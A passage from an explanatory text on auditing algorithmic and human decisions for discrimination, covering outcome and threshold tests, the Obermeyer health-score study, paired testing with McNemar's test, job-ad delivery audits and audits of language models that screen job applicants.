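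Another difficulty is that officers chose whom to frisk, and they may have noticed something that nobody wrote down, such as a nervous answer. If so, the people they frisked were more likely to be armed than people with identical records whom they let go, and the model overstates the risk of those let go. In a sensitivity analysis, Jung and colleagues supposed that a hidden factor raised both the odds of a frisk and the odds of having a weapon, each by up to three times, and could be as common or rare as they chose in each racial group. They recalculated the disparity for many such combinations. Even the smallest disparity they found left Black and Hispanic pedestrians more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians of equal risk.

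When Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the simulated stops, the ranges calculated with the limit of three still covered the true disparities. This makes three a reasonable guess at the strength of a real hidden factor, though the result is far from proof. A revised version of the analysis puts the limit directly on the error in the risk estimates. The function *sens*, written for the statistical language R, performs this version. The analyst enters the largest average gap between true and estimated risk that seems plausible, and the function computes the largest and smallest disparities consistent with it. Weapons were so rare in New York that even an average gap of one percentage point would be a large error.

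### One vendor, many employers

An auditor also has to decide which decisions to count together. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of short online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and the rest are unlikely to get any further. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

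Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 0.90 times the highest, well above four fifths. An earlier study by researchers at pymetrics also pooled the applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that, among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. The positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and the equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%.

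Pooling jobs can hide a gap between groups within each job. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. For the first job the software recommends 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and for the second it recommends 30 from group A and 60 from group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but both groups have a rate of 45% when the jobs are combined. Pooling can also create a gap, as it did when the invented lender's two income bands were combined. The US guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, but the worked example in New York's hiring-software rules appears to combine all of a vendor's positions and employers.

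Hundreds of separate tests will produce some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, so that on average no more than 5% of the positions flagged are false alarms. Without the correction, they would have found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions.

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race, so they expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. Their reasoning is convincing for the number of people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

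The models base their recommendations on how people play the games, so any racial gap must come through the play. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot tell whether the gap comes through skills that the job requires. In terms of the invented lender, they cannot say whether a given feature of play is more like income or more like postcode.

Auditors also compared decisions across employers without regard to race. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, rejections by several firms were about as common as expected from independent decisions. Shared vendors are one plausible reason for the difference. Pymetrics also reuses a person's game results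 for up to 330 days, so one poor result would carry over to every application made through it in that period.

### Following candidates through the stages

When a decision is made in several stages, a gap between groups at one stage may not appear in the final totals. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, by the auditing firm Eticas. A staff member turns each employer's vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching candidates, and the same staff member picks a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

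Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have missed the gaps at the shortlisting stage, which appeared in some kinds of job but not others.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
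| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Tracing candidates also helped show where the gap arose. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so matched women were less than half as likely as matched men to be shortlisted. Differences in who applied or registered cannot explain this drop, because it occurred after matching. At the same stage, women's share rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors.

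The salary bands cannot cover all the records, since men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% overall and no higher than 9.45% in any band. The same candidate can also appear in many pairings, which the significance tests treat as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell does not attribute the disparities to any one cause. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used, which search terms they entered or why they passed over a candidate. The audit therefore shows where women dropped out, but not whether the platform, the staff or the employers' requirements were responsible.

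Comparing the records with the city's workforce showed that people aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, were absent from the data. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this, because the data included no one in that age group. The cause might be exclusion, a failure to reach older people, or a rule applied when preparing the data.

The result of an audit also depends on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points. The groups therefore converged, but by less than the change in the gap implies.

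### Records gathered by the people affected

Both of these audits needed the cooperation of the organisation that held the records. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, did not need Uber's cooperation, because UK data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to assemble the data of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

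An operator that has to hand over data still decides what form the data take, which can make an audit harder. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing in the UK, under which it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger. The data Uber handed over contained fares, but with no number to identify the trip, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to trips by their times. For the year before the change, the column that had held the fare apparently held something else, so they could not calculate Uber's share for that year.

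On average, drivers still received 75% of the fare after the change, as Uber had claimed. But the median share was 71%, and shares on individual trips ranged from less than half the fare to more than the whole fare. The average share per trip is also a poor measure of how the total money is divided, because it counts small and large fares equally. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

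They also found that on trips where Uber's share was higher, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less. This pattern would arise even if Uber set fares and pay independently, because its share is larger when the fare happens to be high or the pay happens to be low. The pattern therefore doesn't show that Uber has a rule for taking more from expensive trips.

The other comparisons are between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after adjustment for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the second. Because this comparison follows the same people, different drivers joining cannot explain the fall in the average, but changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers on the road could. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the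 effect of dynamic pricing on pay. The drivers had volunteered, so people with grievances may be overrepresented.

To find out whether the rule for pay had changed, Binns and colleagues fitted a regression to one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and used it to predict pay in later years. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. A model fitted to 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022. One fitted to 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023, while one fitted to 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024. They conclude that what drivers had learned about pay no longer applied. The method is a good one for any auditor with records from before and after a suspected change, but these results don't clearly support that conclusion. Their table also gives 0.79 for a model fitted to 2017 trips and tested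 on 2023, and 0.83 for one fitted to 2019 and tested on 2024. If the old patterns had stopped applying, those models should have failed too. The score of −54 may be due more to an unusual year of data or an unstable model than to a change in the rule.

### From a pattern to a cause

Records include only cases that got through some earlier selection. If police stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds than white ones, the Black pedestrians in the records will on average be less suspicious, and equal frisk rates would then conceal unequal treatment. Similarly, if a lender's website puts off all but the strongest applicants from one group, that group's approval rate will be misleadingly high. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) describes how Gaebler and colleagues respond by making a narrower claim. In the case of police violence, the analyst estimates the effect of race on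 the use of force only among encounters that led to a stop, without drawing conclusions about what happened before the stop.

Software is easier to study than a police officer in one respect, because a program can react only to the inputs it receives, while an officer can react to something that nobody recorded. If the records contain every input, an auditor doesn't have to worry about hidden factors when asking what the program used. The regression still has to allow for rules in which, say, postcode matters only below a certain income. The pymetrics records included the features of play that the models scored, but in Barcelona the decisions passed through people, and nobody kept a record of their reasons.

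Even complete records cannot show which of two factors determined the decisions if those factors always occur together. Suppose that everyone in a lender's records who lives in a listed postcode earns less than 40,000, and everyone else earns more. A rule that refuses low earners and a rule that refuses people in the listed postcodes would have produced the same decisions. More records of the same kind would not help. To tell the rules apart, the auditor needs a decision about a high earner in a listed postcode or a low earner outside one, which the records cannot provide if no such person has ever applied.

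## Using what happened after the decision

The auditor could not learn from approvals alone whether a lender's postcode list had anything to do with repayment. Records of who repaid contain more information, and in 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to use such outcomes to detect discrimination. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, only the group's most reliable members get loans, and they should repay more often than other borrowers. An auditor can make this comparison, called the outcome test, without knowing everything the lender considered, whereas a regression with controls gives wrong results if an important factor is missing.

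Suppose the invented lender approves 720 applicants from group A and 480 from group B, as before, and that 648 of those in group A (90%) and 456 of those in group B (95%) repay. The formula given earlier yields a z of 3.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. By Becker's reasoning, the lender held group B to a higher standard for approval.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, state the idea formally. Let R be an applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows. The lender approves a member of group g if R is at least t_g, the bar for that group, and discriminates if t_A and t_B differ. The auditor sees neither R nor the bars, so the outcome test compares

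Pr(repaid | approved, group A) with Pr(repaid | approved, group B)

and takes the group with the higher rate to have faced the higher bar. For police searches the direction reverses. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, officers apparently search that group on weaker evidence.

This definition of discrimination covers only double standards. An officer who uses a driver's race to estimate the chance of finding drugs, and then applies the same threshold to everyone, does not discriminate in this sense, although US law generally forbids using race this way.

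### Averages and the bar

The outcome test can indicate a double standard where there is none. In an example by Gaebler and Goel, a lender approves everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, regardless of which of two groups they belong to. Among those approved, 71% of one group and 64% of the other repay. An auditor using the test would conclude that the first group faced a higher bar, but that group merely has more applicants far above 50%.

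The repayment rate is an average over everyone above the bar, but the question is about the people right at it. Economists call the people at the bar marginal and those well above it infra-marginal, so this is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an even simpler case. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers, which looks like discrimination against black drivers. These success rates would be the same if the officers used a threshold of 5% for white drivers and 45% for black drivers, a double standard that favours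 black drivers.

In an early defence of the outcome test, Knowles and colleagues (2001) argued that drivers respond to the risk of a search. In their model, drivers and police adjust to each other until the success rate of searches equals the bar police set for searching someone. Simoiu and colleagues note the objection that this would require every driver to know how likely a search is.

### Estimating the bars

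Simoiu and colleagues instead try to estimate the bars themselves, using the threshold test. They assume that, among drivers of one race in one police department, the chances of carrying contraband follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by its average and spread. The share of the curve above the bar gives the search rate. The average chance among drivers above the bar gives the success rate, or hit rate.

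Each combination of race and department therefore has three unknowns (average, spread and bar) but only two observed rates. For four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations, and many different sets of bars would fit the observed rates.

The test avoids this problem by assuming that each curve's average and spread combine an effect of race, which is the same in every department, with an effect of department, which is the same for every race. The curves then require 206 numbers instead of 800, and the 400 bars bring the total to 606. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the observed rates, while pulling estimates for departments with few stops towards the typical value.

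Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated bar (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Black and white drivers have similar hit rates, but the estimated search threshold is about twice as high for white drivers. The hit rate for Asian drivers suggests discrimination, but their estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers.

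In Raleigh, officers searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4% against 2% of stops), and those searches found contraband more often (16% against 13%). The outcome test therefore indicates discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test indicates discrimination against black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. Under its model, black drivers had the higher hit rate because more of them were obvious cases. This has some independent support, since searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers as in stops of white drivers.

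Simoiu and colleagues still found the gap between the bars when they analysed different years, times of day and age groups separately, and when they simulated officers whose bar varied at random from stop to stop. They also replaced race with the day of the week, and the test correctly found little difference. But the records do not list the suspected offence. If officers reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and suspect such crimes more often in black drivers, the test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

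The assumed shape of the curves matters too. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) replaced the beta distribution with a family of curves that is easier to compute. On 2.7 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, this cut the running time from nearly two hours to under a minute. The estimated bars correlated at 0.95 with those from the original method, and both versions indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. This agreement is only modest reassurance, because the new curves can closely approximate many beta distributions. Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test is sensitive to the form of the model and that the bars are not identifiable from the data alone.

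### Combining two imperfect tests

Gaebler and Goel propose a robust outcome test that needs no curves. It indicates discrimination against a group of loan applicants only if the group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The test indicates discrimination by the invented lender, because group B was approved less often (48% against 72%) and repaid more often. If only one of the two comparisons suggests discrimination against the group, as with black drivers in Raleigh, the result is inconclusive.

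The proof starts by supposing that group B's bar is no higher than group A's.

- If group B has the better repayment prospects, more of its members would clear the same bar, and a lower bar would let in still more. Its approval rate could not be the lower one.
- If group B has the worse prospects, its approved members would repay less often at the same bar, and a lower bar would reduce their repayment rate further. That rate could not be the higher one.

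In neither case can group B have both fewer approvals and better repayment. If an auditor observes both, its bar must be higher.

Each step assumes that as the probability of repayment rises, group B's share of the applicants at that level either keeps rising or keeps falling. This assumption fails if, for example, group B is overrepresented among both very good and very bad risks. Gaebler and Goel construct such a case, in which the lender applies the same 50% bar to both groups. It approves 50% of one group, with a repayment rate of 62%, and 38% of the other, with a repayment rate of 67%, so the robust test wrongly finds discrimination against the second group.

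Simoiu and colleagues had already described two situations with identical search and hit rates but different search thresholds. The thresholds are 30% for "red" drivers and 35% for "blue" drivers in the first situation, and 30% and 25% in the second. Both simple tests point to discrimination against red drivers in each situation, but they are wrong in the second, where blue drivers face the lower threshold. No test that uses only these four rates could distinguish the two situations.

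The papers share an author but differ on how much this should worry an auditor. The earlier one calls the misleading case "quite ordinary". It could arise if innocent members of a minority expect bad treatment and act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from the guilty. In the later paper, Gaebler and Goel call the condition relatively mild. They estimated risks for applicants to an online lender, law school applicants, defendants awaiting court proceedings and people stopped by police, and the condition held approximately in all four groups.

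They then simulated many pairs of bars on these data. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group, while the ordinary outcome test often pointed to the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured. The later paper's argument is therefore stronger for populations like these. However, its risk estimates are approximate, and for the lender they are based on repayment by people who got loans. The condition is least safe to assume where the decision-maker has much better information about one group than the other.

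Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel reject that result partly because it conflicts with earlier research. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but much of the earlier research used related methods.

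The robust test is especially useful to external auditors because it needs only totals for each group, which an agency may publish even if it withholds individual records. It doesn't measure how large the double standard is, and it misses more cases when the groups' underlying risks differ more. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that the agency treats the groups alike.

### The people who were refused

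All these tests use only outcomes for people the lender accepted or the police searched, so they cannot show how many reliable applicants the lender turned away.

The most cautious response is to calculate the extremes. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 480 of them repay. The share of all applicants who would repay is then between 48%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 88%, if all of them would have. Such a wide range seldom settles anything, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about the refused applicants.

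An auditor can narrow the range by predicting the missing results from those of accepted people with similar records, as Jung and colleagues did for pedestrians whom the police did not frisk. This is harder in one respect when software always applies the same rule, because it has never accepted anyone with the same inputs as a refused applicant. The auditor then has to extrapolate from accepted people whose inputs were different.

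Differences between decision-makers can help auditors estimate the risk of people near the bar for release. Gaebler and Goel describe a 2018 study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, which relied on courts assigning judges to cases almost at random. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss their court date. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 10 additional defendants account for 4 missed dates, a rate of 40%. These 10 are the people near the bar, and their rate is well above the judges' averages of 20% and 22.5%. If the same calculation gave 40% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants, the judges would be requiring Black defendants to be lower-risk than white defendants to be released.

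This works only if the auditor knows which judge decided each case and cases were assigned largely at random. A lender's software has no strict and lenient judges to compare, but the lender may have lowered its approval threshold at some point. The auditor can then use the borrowers who qualified only under the lower threshold, if the applicants and the economy have not changed much. Better still, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose some money on them, and an external auditor can rarely force it to approve them.

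Sometimes the records cover only the people who were acted on, as when police record the people they stop but not those they let walk past. Pierson and colleagues used census figures to estimate whom officers could have stopped, assuming that officers were equally likely to encounter any resident of a precinct. They examined about 723,000 New York stops for suspected possession of a weapon. Since the people on a street are not necessarily its residents, they also recalculated the bar for a stop with the white share of the population set at values from half to twice the census figure. The bar stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians, between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians, and between 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic pedestrians.

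### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Software often gives everyone a score and applies one cutoff. This can still amount to different standards for different groups if the same score means different things for each. An auditor who can see the scores can check for this by comparing outcomes among people with equal scores, which avoids the problem of infra-marginality. The auditor also has to choose which outcome to compare.

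*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that many US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment, and one above the 55th prompted a doctor to consider it. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They included later diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs whether or not a patient had entered the programme, so the study avoided the usual problem of having results for only some people.

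Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software did not receive patients' race. Obermeyer and colleagues, who had access to its design, could see that its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The score was therefore biased as a measure of illness even though it predicted costs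 accurately, and an auditor who had checked it only against costs would have missed the bias.

To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the result they predicted.

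| Result predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look like reasonable alternatives by the usual measures of accuracy, but choosing one over another can nearly double the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgment did little to compensate. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

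An auditor without access to the design could still have suspected that the score was built to predict costs, because it matched later costs across the groups but not later illness. This would have been an inference, since decisions and results alone rarely establish what a system was designed to do.

### What has happened since

The study did not name the software or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment on the study. But the developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build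 improvements into a future version, but a successful trial is weaker evidence than an audit of the version hospitals later used.

Later research has used the case to study how developers should choose targets and inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, for example, examines the choice of risk factors. Adding inputs does not necessarily help when the target is wrong. A patient's distance from a clinic might improve a forecast of cost because people who live far away get less care, but for the same reason, including it could make the score a worse guide to illness.

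*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a measure called AEquity, which compares how easily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients when the model's target was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the target was chronic conditions. Developers could therefore use AEquity to reject a target before deploying a system. Among lower-risk patients, however, the racial differences remained significant whichever target the model used.

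In their August 2026 opinion piece *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every important audit should record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal. They write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share to 46.5%. That figure comes from the simulated exchange of patients, but the model that predicted chronic conditions reached 26.7%.

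## Changing one thing in the input and watching the decision

If everyone from a listed postcode had a low income, past records could not show whether the invented lender was reacting to postcode or income. An auditor with query access can make up an application from a high earner in a listed postcode, submit it, and then submit it again with a different postcode.

Suppose an auditor submits two loan applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the lender refuses the first and approves the second, the postcode made the difference, unless the system sometimes gives different answers to the same application. The auditor doesn't have to control for unrecorded differences between applicants, as they would when working from records.

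This is a paired test, like the ones that Daniel's actors carried out in person in the 1960s. A pair that gets two different decisions is a discordant pair. Over many pairs, the effect size is

(b − c) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the first version succeeded, and c is the number in which only the second did. It equals the difference between the two versions' acceptance rates.

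### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 job applications to a screening system twice each, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one.

| | Black-sounding name accepted | Black-sounding name refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name accepted | 500 | 65 |
| White-sounding name refused | 35 | 400 |

The acceptance rates are 56.5% and 53.5%, so the effect is 3 percentage points, or (65 − 35)/1,000.

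To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can ignore the 900 pairs that got the same decision twice. If the names made no difference overall, each of the 100 discordant pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and 65 is three standard deviations away. McNemar's test uses the square of that number:

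(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 100 = 9

The p-value is about 0.003. Some auditors first subtract 1 from the difference between b and c, as Gao, Jiang and Yan do in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). This correction makes the test slightly more conservative, and here it lowers the statistic to 8.41 and raises the p-value to about 0.004. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 5 points.

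Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had used 2,000 different applications, half with each kind of name, and found the same acceptance rates, a standard two-group comparison would give a z of only 1.35 and a p-value of 0.18. Applicants differ in many ways that affect their chances, which could easily produce a 3-point gap between two unpaired groups.

### How many pairs to submit

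Before starting, the auditor should work out how many pairs it would take to detect an effect worth knowing about. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The approximate number of pairs is

n = 7.85 × D / d²

where D is the expected share of discordant pairs and d is the effect to be detected. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the 0.05 significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. If 10% of pairs are discordant, detecting an effect of 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 pairs. Without pairing, it would take about 4,300 applications in each group.

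Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. An audit with 100 pairs would usually miss any effect smaller than about 9 points, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that none exists. The auditor has to guess D in advance, most obviously from a small trial run.

### Systems that answer at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Operators can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this does not make a model fully predictable.

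Suppose a model accepts a particular application 70% of the time, whatever the name. Two submissions that differ only in the name will get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and an auditor who attributed these changes to the name would be wrong. McNemar's test still works because random changes are equally likely in both directions, but they increase the number of pairs needed to detect an effect. To interpret the share of pairs with different decisions, the auditor also has to submit unchanged applications twice and count how often the decision changes.

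Models can quite often change their decisions even when the input stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements from *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), in which six models reversed their decisions on unchanged clinical cases between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. For one system, the rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's sex changed the answers of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers on unchanged cases.

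In their audit of advice on pain, Young and Matthews gave both versions of each case the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. This makes the answers less likely to differ by chance alone.

An auditor can also submit each version many times. If a model accepts one version of an application in 150 of 200 attempts and the other in 120 of 200, the difference has a z-score of 3.2, and the name very probably matters for that application. But 200 different pairs are more useful for estimating the average effect than 200 repeats of one pair, because repeating one pair doesn't reveal how the effect varies between applicants.

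### Résumés sent to employers

The audits of hiring software use a design that researchers developed to test human employers. An employer would notice two identical résumés, so researchers send different résumés and assign the names at random. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago, the 50% advantage for white-sounding names was a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Employers called back roughly 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names, according to Gao and colleagues, so the rate for white-sounding names would be about 9.7%. The later experiment, with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, found a smaller gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations.

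Software is easier to test than people. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur point out that openly testing a firm's recruiters would take a lot of staff time, and that people can behave differently when they know they are being watched. A program can answer thousands of queries using few resources.

### Job advertisements on live platforms

Some systems, such as the software that decides which users see an advertisement, don't take applications that an auditor could alter. They act on real people, and an auditor can't change a person's sex and rerun the decision. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) changed the advertisement instead in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*.

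Researchers bought pairs of advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces had different shares of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. Each pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, so changes in who was online or what other advertisers bid would affect both advertisements alike. If the platform chose viewers only by their qualifications, women should make up about the same share of viewers for both.

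LinkedIn told advertisers which counties the people who saw their ads lived in, but not their sex. Imana and colleagues therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of men from half the state's counties and women from the other half, so they could infer a viewer's sex from their county.

They tested each pair of jobs on three audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, in line with the employers' existing workforces. On LinkedIn only one did, and only just, which is unremarkable because nine tests of a fair system have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of that difference.)

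The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. In one comparison, women were 233 of the 474 Domino's viewers whose sex was known (49%) and 232 of the 426 such Instacart viewers (54%). The difference gives a z of about 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance, but a test of this size would usually not detect a gap smaller than about 9 percentage points. LinkedIn also withheld the county when very few people there had seen the ad, which left the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers unknown in the runs the paper breaks down.

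When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of people likely to respond, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. Changing the employer therefore changed who saw the advertisement even when the advertiser hadn't asked for likely responders. This doesn't show that the software used sex as an input, since it may have predicted clicks from browsing habits that differ between men and women. Ruling out qualifications as an explanation also depends on how well the jobs match, and Nvidia and Netflix may want different kinds of engineers.

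### Language models that screen applicants

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each containing a résumé and answers from a video interview. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings by group. Whether Black or white applicants did better depended on the cutoff score, and a gap in either direction might have reflected real differences in qualifications. They therefore made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them.

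The models rated women slightly higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, this held when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. In the supplement to the later version, *Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities* (2025), which covers 11 models, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in that version that developers' attempts to train biases out of the models may be the cause, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

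Gao and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models. They used about 6,000 real job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Only white-sounding name accepted | Only Black-sounding name accepted | Gap in favour of white-sounding names |
|---|---|---|---|
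| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
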